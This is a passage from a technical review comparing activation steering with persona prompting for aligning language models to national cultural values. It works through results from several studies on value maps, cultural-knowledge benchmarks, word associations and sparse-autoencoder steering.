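Four of those five are about religion, authority, children and abortion, which belong to the traditional versus secular-rational axis. On the survival versus self-expression axis, only homosexuality passed in the expected direction. Happiness, petitions and the priority on security showed no reliable relationship. Dang and colleagues explain that their happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, while the survey asks people how happy they are. A sample of 65 can easily miss a moderate correlation, so these dilemmas may be better measures than the results suggest.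 Still, there is much less evidence that the study measures self-expression correctly than that it measures traditional values correctly.

The researchers could also have placed the same 65 people on the map twice, once from their survey answers and once from their dilemma answers, to measure how far the change in questionnaire moves a population. They reported correlations instead, so part of a model's distance from Vietnam may be due to the difference between the two questionnaires.

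Two human reviewers and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 300 test dilemmas was relevant, neutral and realistic. At least two of the three accepted 296 dilemmas, and all three accepted 239. They disagreed mostly about neutrality. Claude judged 25 dilemmas not neutral, one human reviewer judged 15 not neutral, and the other objected to none on neutrality.

### Two prompts and two hybrids

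The basic prompt gives only the nationality. The advanced prompt is the survey profile described earlier, in which a persona such as Aarav from India or Mateo from Mexico has his country's typical answers.

Survey records support the earlier suspicion that the Mexican profile uses a reversed answer scale. The catalogue entry for IHSN's *World Values Survey 1981, Wave 1* (2021) lists the happiness answers from 1 ("very happy") to 4 ("not at all happy"), and about 81% of Mexicans chose 1 or 2 that year. In IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021), the Mexican average was 1.387, which is closest to "very happy". If the numbers are reversed but the labels are not, the average becomes 3.613, which is closest to "not at all happy", the prompt's description of Mateo.

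The error did not necessarily make the advanced prompt score worse. Unhappiness counts towards survival values, so it would push a model towards Mexico's position if the model's default answers were too self-expressive. The researchers may also have reversed the scale when they calculated Mexico's position, which would have shifted that position too.

The researchers steered with the two value-axis vectors described earlier, which they built from each dilemma followed by one option or the other, without naming a country. The first hybrid combines these vectors with a persona prompt. For the second, the researchers appear to have built the vectors with the persona prompt included. Both hybrids presumably use the advanced prompt, since the researchers refer to it when discussing the hybrid results.

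In the first hybrid, only the prompt and the steering strength α differed between countries. With Qwen, α was 0.35 for India and 0.28 for Mexico.

To choose the steering strength α, the researchers built a trial vector from 180 dilemmas and tried values from 0 to 0.6 on another 120. They kept the value that brought the model closest to the target country, rebuilt the vector from all 300, and ran the final test on the remaining dilemmas. They stopped at 0.6 because stronger steering had little further effect and made the text less fluent.

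### How close the models came

Qwen's results for India show the pattern the researchers emphasise. Without a prompt, Qwen was 3.59 map units from the Indian position. The basic prompt reduced this distance by about 3%, to 3.48, the advanced prompt by about 33%, to 2.40, and the first hybrid by about 82%, to 0.63.

To test such differences, the researchers recalculated the distances on 10,000 random samples of 300 dilemmas, each drawn from the test set with repeats allowed. The basic prompt's improvement for India ranged from −0.11 to 0.32 in the middle 95% of samples, so it could easily be zero. The range was 0.79 to 1.59 for the advanced prompt and 2.60 to 3.29 for the first hybrid.

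The distances for all the combinations of model and country were:

| Model | Target | Default | Advanced prompt | First hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Gemma | India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma | Mexico | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| Gemma | Vietnam | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Llama | Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Llama | India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama | Mexico | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
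| Llama | Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Qwen | Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Qwen | India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen | Mexico | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 |

Averaged over the 12 rows, the distance is 2.82 by default, 2.24 with the advanced prompt and 1.17 with the first hybrid. The basic prompt never brought a model more than 0.23 units closer, and it moved Llama slightly away from India, Mexico and Vietnam. After a correction for the number of tests, the basic prompt's improvement was significant in only 1 of the 12 combinations, Gemma on Denmark. The improvements from the two hybrids were significant in 22 of 24 combinations.

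Dang and colleagues conclude that steering is robust and that prompting alone is unreliable. They support the second claim with the basic prompt, which gave significant results in 1 of 12 model-country pairs. The advanced prompt gave significant results in 5 of 12: all four countries for Gemma, India for Qwen and none for Llama. A fairer summary would be that the advanced prompt worked on Gemma, mostly failed on Qwen and failed on Llama.

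The gain from the hybrids also depends heavily on the model. Qwen ended up within 0.63 units of every country. Llama started closest to the human positions on average but moved least, and with the first hybrid it was still more than one unit away from all four countries. Adding a prompt mainly pushed Gemma further in the direction the vector had already moved it, while for Qwen it also changed the direction.

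Gemma is also the model for which the prompt alone sometimes did better. With the advanced prompt, it was 1.19 units from Denmark and 1.18 from Vietnam, compared with 1.63 and 1.67 for the first hybrid. The second hybrid came closest to Vietnam, at 0.96, but was 2.09 units from Denmark, hardly better than the default. The 95% ranges for the advanced prompt and the first hybrid overlap in both countries, so those two might rank differently on another set of dilemmas.

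The results for Gemma are odd if the hybrid contains the advanced prompt, because the search for α included 0, which would leave only the prompt. The search selected 0.06 for Denmark and 0.12 for Vietnam, so a little steering seemed to help on the 120 tuning dilemmas, but it made results worse on the test dilemmas. The choice of α may therefore be unstable, at least for Gemma.

For Denmark, the researchers may also have tested strengths of the wrong sign. They did not test negative strengths for the hybrids because they thought these would work against the prompt. But Dang and Masud had found that a strength of +0.2 on the self-expression axis moved Gemma towards survival values in legal dilemmas, although they define the vector as pointing towards self-expression. Denmark is further towards self-expression than Gemma's default answers, so a negative strength might have moved Gemma towards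 Denmark's values.

### Whether the vector beats the prompt

The table has no rows for steering without a prompt, so it doesn't show that changing a model's activations works better than telling it whom to represent. The statistical correction covers 12 tests per country, which is three models times four methods (the two prompts and the two hybrids). Dang and colleagues report that the hybrids were closer on average than the vectors alone or the prompts alone in all three models. This shows that a vector can add something to a prompt, but not whether a vector by itself would have beaten the advanced prompt.

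Each significance test compares a method with the model's default answers, so the tests don't compare the hybrids with the prompts either. For Qwen this hardly matters, because the gap between prompt and hybrid is so large. For Llama, the 95% ranges of the advanced prompt and the first hybrid overlap for Denmark, India and Vietnam. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, since both methods faced the same dilemmas, but a direct test would have settled the question.

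A bigger problem is that the researchers tuned only α. They tested the Indian hybrid on new dilemmas but scored it on the same two coordinates to which they had tuned it. They did not tune the advanced prompt, which an automatic search like Eren and colleagues' would have rewritten until it came close to India.

The advanced prompt contains the country's survey answers, but the model still had to apply them to situations that the prompt doesn't mention. A profile in which abortion is rarely justifiable and God is very important gives little indication of how Aarav would settle a dispute at work. Abels and colleagues found that larger models tended to make better use of value descriptions, so small models may be especially bad at making that connection. The same profile might work much better with a 100-billion-parameter model, though nobody has shown that steering wouldn't improve too.

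Tuning could even reduce the distance without making a model more Indian. A model that assigns a probability near 1 to the secular option in every dilemma sits at the edge of the map. Anything that makes its choices less certain will move P towards 0.5 and its position towards the middle of each scale. India, Mexico and Vietnam may well be closer to the middle than the model's default is, so a vector that made its choices less certain could bring it closer to all three, and α would determine how much.

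When the researchers used a vector alone with a negative α, the model moved in the opposite direction on the map. A vector that only added noise wouldn't do that, which counts against hesitation as the whole explanation. But a vector with a real direction can still leave the model near the middle of the map because the researchers tuned its strength, so both explanations can be partly right.

Two additions would help separate them. The researchers could tune a random vector of the same length in the same way and see how close it brings the model to the country. They could also compare the model with the country on all ten questions, because a model can match India's two coordinates while expressing too much national pride and too little religion. If steering beat the random vector and brought most of the ten answers closer to the country's, the case for it would be much stronger.

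Unequal tuning can also make steering look worse. The steering baseline in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* changes only one layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, with α fixed at 1.5. According to the paper, a more thorough search, with several layers and better contrastive prompts, might improve it. A poor result for such a vector would therefore be weak evidence about steering in general, just as the basic prompt's 1 in 12 is weak evidence about prompting.

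### Two axes that move together

A researcher who wants to make a model more traditional may not want to change its views on self-expression. With these vectors, it's hard to do one without the other. Dang and colleagues measure the side effect with the entanglement ratio:

E = |movement along the untargeted axis| / |movement along the targeted axis|

A ratio of 0 means that the vector affects only the axis it was built for. At 1, it moves the model equally far along both. The average ratios were:

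| Model | Method | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Vector alone | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | First hybrid | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Vector alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama | First hybrid | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | Vector alone | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | First hybrid | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

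Adding a prompt to the vector lowered the ratio most in Llama, from 0.72 to 0.53, although the ratio for the combined method had a standard deviation of 0.19. In the workplace dilemmas, the ratio rose slightly in all three models. Prompts without a vector also moved the models along both axes, so the problem isn't specific to steering.

Suppose that a country is two units more traditional than the model and has the same position on the other axis. With a ratio of 0.8, each unit that the vector moves the model towards tradition also moves it 0.8 units away from the country on the other axis. The model is closest to the country when it has moved 1.22 units towards tradition, which puts it 0.98 units off on the other axis. It is then still 1.25 units away, so even the best α closes less than half of the gap.

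The second vector could cancel the side effect in theory. If its ratio is also 0.8 and its unwanted movement is in the same direction, a net change of two units would require 5.6 units of movement from one vector and 4.4 units from the other in the opposite direction. The effect of these vectors levels off at moderate strengths, so they probably can't produce movements that large. The two vectors also moved the models along nearly the same path on the map, which suggests that they are close to being the same vector.

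Dang and colleagues reply that the two axes are related among people too, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Dang and Masud had earlier called the entanglement a "critical validation" of how the models represent human values, because economic development tends to make societies both more secular and more self-expressive. The June version says more cautiously that the entanglement isn't necessarily an artefact.

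Survey research gives the axes some support. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents them as the two major dimensions on which cultures differ, and Abels and colleagues note that independent studies have found similar structures. Two dimensions can still be correlated, and Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) described these axes and other widely used scales of cultural difference as highly correlated, with considerable overlap in what they measure.

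But a correlation of 0.474 isn't strong enough to explain the ratios. If both axes have a similar spread, a country that is one unit more secular than average will be about 0.47 units more self-expressive than average. The vectors alone moved the models 0.72 to 0.81 units on the unintended axis for each unit on the intended one. Some of the excess may arise because the ratio ignores the direction of the unwanted movement, so random shifts can only raise it. Even so, these results don't show that the models have learned the human relationship at its actual strength.

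The side effect would still be a problem even if the match were exact. A correlation of 0.474 means that one axis accounts for about 22% of the variation between countries on the other, so many countries are more traditional, or more self-expressive, than their position on the other axis would suggest. Researchers have to move the axes separately to simulate those countries.

### Family, law and the workplace

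A vector's effect can depend on the subject of the dilemma. Dang and Masud applied the self-expression vector at a strength of 0.2 and measured its effect on each of the three kinds of dilemma separately. On legal dilemmas, Gemma moved 1.0 units along the intended axis and 2.3 along the other. That ratio of unwanted to intended movement, 2.3, is much worse than Gemma's average of 0.77 for legal dilemmas, so most of the movement in an individual setting can be unwanted even when the average ratio is below 1.

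Qwen moved 0.15 units towards self-expression in the workplace dilemmas and 0.22 towards survival in the legal ones. These shifts nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall shift of −0.0013 on the intended axis. Llama was more consistent, moving between 0.17 and 0.26 units towards survival in all three types of dilemma.

These differences remained when the researchers added a prompt and tuned α for each country. For each axis, they calculated how much of the gap between the model and the country the first hybrid had closed:

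ρ = (steered position − default position) / (country's position − default position)

A value of 1 is an exact match, a value above 1 means the model went too far, and a negative value means it moved away. In the legal dilemmas, Qwen overshot Vietnam on both axes (1.10 and 1.15) and Mexico on the self-expression axis (1.16). Gemma overshot India on the traditional axis (1.06). Llama scored no higher than 0.53 in any kind of dilemma. For Denmark, Gemma had negative values on the self-expression axis in all three kinds of dilemma, from −0.40 to −0.17, but closed between 22% and 54% of the gap on the traditional axis.

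A single α for each country is therefore a compromise between topics. The researchers could tune it separately for family, law and work, but each would need its own target, and the survey gives every country only one position. People may also make more traditional choices about their families than about the law. Without human answers to the dilemmas from each country, we can't tell whether Qwen's legal answers overshoot the ones Vietnamese people would give or only the country's average position.

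## Tests of cultural knowledge and word association

The right answer to some questions depends on the country, such as which alcoholic drink is most common or which first name a person is likely to have. Researchers can score each of these answers separately, whereas a position on the cultural map is an average over many answers. In the most direct comparison, naming the country in the prompt beat a steering vector on all four sets of questions. Two methods that learn the intervention from examples did better than the prompts they were compared with, but the researchers had trained them on the same kind of answers they tested.

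### Naming a country and only implying it

Veselovsky and colleagues compiled nearly 12,000 forced-choice questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, each with two options, one of them American. The city questions ask where the user most likely lives, with options such as Chicago and Istanbul. The name questions ask for the user's likely first name, and the two options are similarly popular names. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a third set, called o1-distilled, about food, drink, traditions and laws. One of its questions asks for the most common alcoholic drink, with rakı and whiskey as the options. The fourth set comes from CulturalBench, an existing benchmark, and GPT-4o removed the country names from its questions.

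The researchers define the explicit-implicit gap as a model's accuracy with an explicit cue minus its accuracy with an implicit one. The explicit version is in English and starts with "I live in Turkey". The implicit version is the same question in Turkish, with no country named. They asked every question twice with the options swapped, because models often favour one position. The gaps for seven models were:

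| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
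| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Larger models had smaller gaps. Averaged over the five countries, the gap was 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.22 for Gemma-2-27B. A steering vector could therefore improve small models the most.

The last column is surprising because both versions of the American questions are in English. They differ only in the sentence "I live in the United States", yet adding it raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points. The gain would be close to zero if these models treated every English speaker as American. Without the sentence, Gemma-2-9B chose the American option 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the other four countries' questions, it chose the local option 53% to 63% of the time. Without a cue, Gemma therefore appears to have no strong preference for American or local answers on this benchmark. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too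 widely used to point to one country.

If the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, part of GPT-4o's gap reflects caution. Without an explicit cue, it declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, which is sensible when a stranger asks for such personal details. The figure for Aya is also uncertain. A second table in the paper gives average accuracies of 0.763 with the explicit cue and 0.697 with the implicit one, a gap of only 0.07, while the five gaps above average 0.30. The two tables may differ in how they pool the questions or treat invalid answers. The treatment of invalid answers could matter because Aya failed to answer 11% to 18% of the questions in each set when it had no context.

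A cue can work without naming a country. When the prompt stated only the user's language ("I am currently speaking Turkish"), Gemma-2-9B reached 0.838, compared with 0.881 when it named the country. GPT-4o did about equally well with either cue, but the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.645 with the language, compared with 0.898 with the country. Adding a single word before the question, chosen at random from a local dish, city, currency and object (such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey), cut Gemma-2-9B's average gap from 0.35 to 0.16.

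### How much of the cue's benefit a vector recovers

The researchers then tried to get the same benefit in Gemma-2-9B without any cue in the prompt. They built one vector per country from English questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They added the vector at a single layer, only while the model generated new tokens.

The share of the cue's benefit that the vector recovers is

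(accuracy with vector − accuracy with no explicit cue) / (accuracy with explicit cue − accuracy with no explicit cue)

Calculated from the paper's accuracies, the shares are:

| Questions | No explicit cue | English-derived vector | Explicit cue | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.466 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 76% |
| Names | 0.552 | 0.734 | 0.914 | 50% |
| CulturalBench | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.882 | 36% |
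| o1-distilled | 0.484 | 0.614 | 0.844 | 36% |

The explicit cue outperformed the vector on all four sets. The vector came closest on cities, where the model only has to match a city such as Istanbul to its country. On the two sets about customs and daily life, it recovered about a third of the explicit cue's benefit. On CulturalBench, the vector's improvement over no cue is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

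The results also differ by country. The vector recovered 76% of the cue's benefit for Russia, 57% for Turkey, 48% for the United States, 42% for Bangladesh and 19% for France. Luther and Brown's French personas also did badly, but here the French prompt worked well, with an accuracy of 0.884, so Gemma evidently contains the knowledge needed for the French answers and the vector failed to elicit it.

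The prompt did better than the steering vector even though only the vector was tuned. Veselovsky and colleagues chose the best layer and steering strength (α) for each country, apparently using the benchmark questions, and compared the result with one fixed prompt sentence. The vector might still have done better at a higher α, because they tested only values from −2 to 2, and 2 was the best for four of the five countries.

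A sentence such as "I live in Turkey" was the weakest of the three types of prompt for GPT-5.4 on survey questions. It works better on these tests because many of the questions are about the user. Someone who lives in Turkey probably lives in a Turkish city, but where the user lives doesn't indicate which opinion a model should give on abortion.

On forced-choice questions, building a vector and searching for its best layer helped roughly as much as putting one local word, such as "baklava", before the question. Averaged over the five countries, the vector recovered about 49% of the explicit cue's benefit, and one local word closed about 53% of the gap. The two experiments used slightly different prompt formats, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Veselovsky and colleagues see the vector's main advantages in open-ended writing, where explicit cues make stories more alike and more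 stereotyped.

### Moving a vector to other questions, languages and countries

To test whether a vector works on questions unlike the ones used to build it, the researchers built one from the name questions alone and applied it to all four sets. Accuracy was 0.896 on cities, 0.771 on names, 0.798 on CulturalBench and 0.624 on o1-distilled. These figures are slightly higher than those for the vector built from all four sets, but most of the differences are within the margins of error. A vector built from pairs of names such as Sergey and Bill therefore also helped Gemma choose local food and customs. However, the four sets are alike in that the alternative to the local answer is often American.

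The vectors also work across languages. A vector from English pairs raised the share of local answers to questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and subtracting it moved the answers towards American ones. Vectors from pairs in the local language did better for Bangladesh and France but worse for Russia and Turkey.

The researchers also built a vector by subtracting the activations for an English question from those for its translation, instead of comparing prompts with and without a country. This vector raised accuracy by about 7 points on average, compared with about 16 points for the English vector with the country named. Language is a poor substitute for country in both vectors and prompts.

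The researchers tested for a universal vector by averaging the vectors of four countries and applying the result to the fifth, leaving out each country in turn. Accuracy rose from 0.559 to 0.680 for Turkey and from 0.532 to 0.690 for Russia, but only from 0.547 to 0.586 for France. Gemma may have a general direction for "answer as people do where this language is spoken". Alternatively, the vector may only steer the model away from the American option, which would be enough to score well when there are only two options.

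Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country, so that random guessing would give 0.20:

| Country | No explicit cue | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Explicit cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.418 | 0.537 | 0.719 | 0.863 |
| France | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.860 |
| Russia | 0.286 | 0.565 | 0.542 | 0.914 |
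| Turkey | 0.285 | 0.441 | 0.526 | 0.841 |
| United States | 0.219 | 0.371 | 0.596 | 0.848 |

The American row is the most informative. In the five-option test, adding the average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors raised the share of American answers from 0.219 to 0.371, which a vector that meant "not American" could not have done. But in the two-option test, the best setting for the United States was α = −2, so subtracting that average produced more American answers, as we'd expect if it partly meant "not American". The two-option scores probably reflect both cultural information and this "not American" meaning, so the five-option scores are better evidence that the vectors carry cultural information.

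Even five options can't show how precise a vector is, because these five countries are so far apart. When Gemma was steered with the Turkish vector and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which comes from the Levant. A test with Turkish, Syrian and Lebanese answers would have revealed that mistake. The explicit cue also still has a large lead in the harder test. A country's own vector raised average accuracy from 0.29 to 0.54, while the sentence "I live in" followed by the country raised it to 0.87.

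### Language vectors on top of a prompt

A steering vector that performs worse than a prompt could still improve results when combined with one. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe such a combination in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*. They entered it in the shared task that extends the BLEnD benchmark to more languages and countries, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is much larger than the models in most steering studies. They told the model in the prompt that the question was "for someone living in" the relevant region, and most of the task's questions presumably named the country as well, like the one about which sports men watch most in Ireland.

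The researchers built the vectors from FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. For each language, they averaged the activations over 1,000 sentences and subtracted the average for the other languages. Because the sentences have the same content in every language, the vectors contain nothing about local customs except what the model associates with the language. They hoped this association would be strong enough, since earlier work had found that models' representations of language and culture overlap.

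The match between languages and countries was sometimes loose. Ecuador, Mexico and Spain shared one Spanish vector, so steering couldn't help the model tell them apart. Questions about Algeria were paired with a vector for Kabyle, a Berber language, and Tamil questions about Sri Lanka with one for Sinhala.

The entry scored 86.96% on the multiple-choice questions and came seventh out of 17 teams. The winner scored 96.78%. The entry did better than the winner on Egypt (94.84% against 91.03%) and worse on Bulgaria (94.60% against 99.54%). We can't tell from these scores how much steering contributed, because the entry also used a large model and a prompt that named the region. The organisers couldn't score the team's short answers because the file was corrupted.

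Al Ghussin and colleagues then measured how much steering contributed by running the same questions with and without the vector. The largest gain for any country and language was about 1.5 percentage points, and some combinations got worse. No configuration gained as much as 0.5 points on average across countries.

The best layer also changed from test to test. The researchers chose layer 26 using the development questions. On the evaluation questions, layer 2 was best with the prompt that names the region and layer 3 with a generic prompt. For short answers, the best layers were 8 and 7. With an average effect below half a point and dozens of layers to choose from, the best layer may have come first partly by chance.

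To test whether the language vectors had a specific effect, the researchers replaced them with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors had almost no effect when averaged over four draws. The language vectors had larger effects, but these included both gains and losses, and some of the largest were losses. The language vectors therefore did more than add noise, but they did not reliably help.

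The steering may also have been too weak to have much effect. The researchers scaled each vector to length 1 and usually multiplied it by 1, while the residual stream in a large model can be many times longer. Stronger steering in early layers made several models' answers worse, but Aya-Expanse-32B and Qwen3-32B got their best overall scores at a strength of 5, the highest tested. A wider search at later layers might have found larger gains, though testing more settings would also have made it more likely that some gains were due to chance.

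Naming the region in the prompt tended to help on multiple-choice questions, but the generic prompt was often better on short answers. For a question about a popular snack at amusement parks in Azerbaijan, the generic prompt produced "Somsa/Samsa", while the prompt that named the region produced a full sentence about pakhlava, a sweet pastry. The second answer is plausible, but a scorer that looks for a short matching phrase is more likely to reject it. A prompt can thus improve the content of an answer but lose points for its style, and researchers who used only short answers could mistake this for a failure of prompting.

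The researchers conclude that prompts and steering should be tuned together. They didn't compare their vectors with ones built from cultural questions, such as those of Veselovsky and colleagues, or with stronger prompts. Their result is therefore evidence against adding language vectors to a prompt that already names the region, and is less informative about other kinds of steering.

### Learning associations from people

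The vectors described so far are differences between averages and required no training. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained their intervention on human data from word association tests, in which a person sees a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind. For "red", many people say "blue" or "blood", but British participants are also likely to say "anger", as in seeing red, and Australians are likely to say "bureaucracy", as in red tape.

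The data come from the Small World of Words project, which has over 3 million English responses and over 2 million Chinese ones. Dai and colleagues used four groups: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand together, and China. They kept the 881 cue words common to all four groups, trained the model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest.

Their method, CultureSteer, changes the model's final representation h of the text before the model predicts the next word:

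h′ = h + ε h W_c

W_c is a learned matrix for culture c, and ε is 0.001. The adjustment depends on h, so it can move "red" and "bread" in different directions, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every input. The model predicts a word for each cue, and training changes W_c to make the word that a person gave more likely.

The researchers also trained the language model itself with LoRA, which adds small sets of trainable weights to a model, so CultureSteer combines steering with fine-tuning.

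To score a model, the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about what people associate with the cue and ranked candidate words by their probability. The score, PWR@K, gives more credit for finding the associations that people mention most often. If the human list has N words, then

PWR@K = (sum of 1/i over the human words that appear in the model's top K) / (sum of 1/i for i from 1 to N)

where i is a word's position in the human list. Suppose people's three most common responses to "red" are "blue", "blood" and "anger", and the list ends there. A model whose top K includes "blue" and "anger" but not "blood" scores (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 73%. Real lists are longer, which limits the score when K is small. With 50 human words, a model that picked exactly the top three would score only 41% at K = 3.

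The average scores over the four groups, in percent, were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, K = 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, K = 20 | Qwen2.5-7B, K = 3 | Qwen2.5-7B, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural prompt | 9.98 | 34.04 | 12.03 | 29.60 |
| Culture-Specific Prompt | 22.08 | 46.48 | 16.98 | 42.73 |
| Cross-Culture Think prompt | 19.36 | 42.73 | 17.56 | 43.74 |
| Best of the culture-tuned models | 16.65 | 38.70 | 14.17 | 36.11 |
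| CultureSteer | 26.92 | 58.58 | 27.85 | 60.14 |

CultureSteer had the highest score in every column, but the prompts still beat all the models that other researchers had fine-tuned on cultural data. At K = 3, the better prompt achieved 71% of CultureSteer's improvement over no prompt on Llama, but only 35% on Qwen. Both models did best on American associations by default. For China, CultureSteer raised Llama's score at K = 3 to only 12.77, compared with 10.52 for the better prompt. The difference was larger on Qwen (21.78 against 15.56).

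These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from steering. CultureSteer combines the culture matrix with LoRA training on word associations, and that training could raise the scores by itself, for example by teaching the model that people tend to respond to a cue with short, common words.

This also affects the comparison with prompts. CultureSteer was trained on human responses to about 600 cue words, while Dai and colleagues describe their prompts only as ways of stating the culture. If the prompts contained none of those responses, the comparison is between a model trained on the task and one given only an instruction. A fairer prompt would include a few dozen cue words with the responses that people in the target country gave. Alternatively, a model could be trained in the same way but without the culture matrix, then given a persona prompt. That would show whether steering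 adds anything when both models have had the same training.

### Learning a sparse vector from preferred answers

*YaPO*, from January 2026, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the vector. The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model in this section. Each training example has a question, a preferred answer that fits the target country and a rejected answer that doesn't. The researchers adjusted the vector until adding it made the preferred answer relatively more likely and subtracting it did the opposite.

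For one example, let r be the logarithm of the factor by which the steered model changes an answer's probability. When the vector is added, training tries to maximise

log σ(β (r_preferred − r_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the vector may move the model. With a vector that does nothing, both values of r are 0 and σ is 0.5. If the vector doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is log 4, and with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8. A method called BiPO already trained ordinary vectors in this way.

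The new element is that the vector acts on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turns the activation h into features, the researchers add the trained vector v to the features, set any negative values to zero and convert the result back:

h′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + λv)) + (h − Dec(Enc(h)))

Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and λ is the steering strength. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so the last bracket adds back what is lost. If v is zero, h′ equals h and the model behaves normally. The researchers expected separate features to help distinguish neighbouring cultures, which a dense vector might blur together. Training was faster than with BiPO. For Egypt and Nepal, the loss fell below 0.1 in fewer than 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600.

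The dataset spans five groups of languages and compares countries that share a language, such as Morocco and Egypt. Every question comes with an explicit cue ("I am from Morocco") and without one, so that the model has to infer the country from the dialect and the situation. The study has no separate persona prompt among its baselines, but the unsteered model's score on questions with the cue serves as one. The average scores for Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal were:

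| Steering | With explicit cue | Without explicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Difference of averages | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Average of sparse features | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| BiPO | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| YaPO | 44.0% | 38.2% |

Here steering beat the prompt. The trained vector without the cue scored 38.2%, the cue without a vector scored 26.2%, and the two together scored 44.0%. Veselovsky and colleagues found the opposite. The main reason for the difference seems to be that the cue added only about 4 points in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 33 in their steering experiment with Gemma-2-9B. A small model may have learned too little about how Brazilian customs differ from Portuguese ones for the word "Brazil" to help much.

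The vectors, by contrast, were built using examples of the right answers. They didn't need to be trained, since a plain difference of averages came within 1.2 points of YaPO's average score when the question included the cue. It did better than YaPO for Brazil (44.0% against 41.6%) and Mozambique (40.9% against 37.2%), but YaPO's average was higher because of its results for Portugal.

The advantage was smaller in Arabic. With the cue in the question, YaPO added 4.6 points for Egypt, 4.1 for Saudi Arabia, 1.9 for the Levant and 1.4 for Morocco. The difference of averages lowered the scores for the Levant and Morocco. So whether steering beats a prompt by a wide margin depends on the countries as well as the method.

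The Moroccan results also show that a small explicit-implicit gap can accompany poor accuracy. Unsteered Gemma scored 12.6% both with and without the cue, so its gap was zero even though it did badly. The YaPO researchers therefore divide the gap by the average of the two accuracies, raised to a power between 0 and 1. For the three Portuguese-speaking countries, the ordinary gap grew from 4.3 to 5.8 points with YaPO, while the gap divided by average accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.14. At least for these countries, the claim that YaPO closes the gap depends on which measure we use.

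Another problem with the paper's formula is that it does the division separately for each question and then averages the results. Each answer to a multiple-choice question scores either 0 or 1, so a question contributes to the gap only when one score is 0 and the other is 1, and the average accuracy is then always one half. The result is the ordinary gap multiplied by a constant, so the formula doesn't correct anything. The correction works only if the researchers average the accuracies over all questions before dividing, as in the calculation above.

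The prompt baseline was also weak. "I am from Morocco" describes the user, and the study didn't test a role-play instruction or a prompt with a few of the training examples. A prompt with examples would be the natural comparison, because it would contain some of the same information used to create the vector.

Google's Gemini generated the answers, which the researchers then filtered and curated. A high score therefore means that Gemma chose the answers Gemini gave as typical of Moroccans or Brazilians. If Gemini's answers reflect stereotypes, training will put the same stereotypes into the vector, and the test will count them as correct.

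## Open-ended writing judged for faithfulness, stereotypes and variety

Steering works best in free text. In the forced-choice tests, the sentence "I live in Turkey" beat a steering vector in Gemma-2-9B. When the same model writes stories, recipes and letters, language-model judges tend to prefer the steered versions. Two studies report this, and both use the same 24 prompts, which Veselovsky and colleagues compiled. A few prompts invite local content, such as "Write me a recipe for a local dish", but most don't, such as those that ask for a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars or a sunset described without the words red, orange and yellow.

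### Naming a country makes stories more alike

Veselovsky and colleagues had five models answer each prompt 30 times in several languages, with and without an explicit cue. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a vector representing its content, and measured the cosine similarity between answers, which is higher when the answers are more alike.

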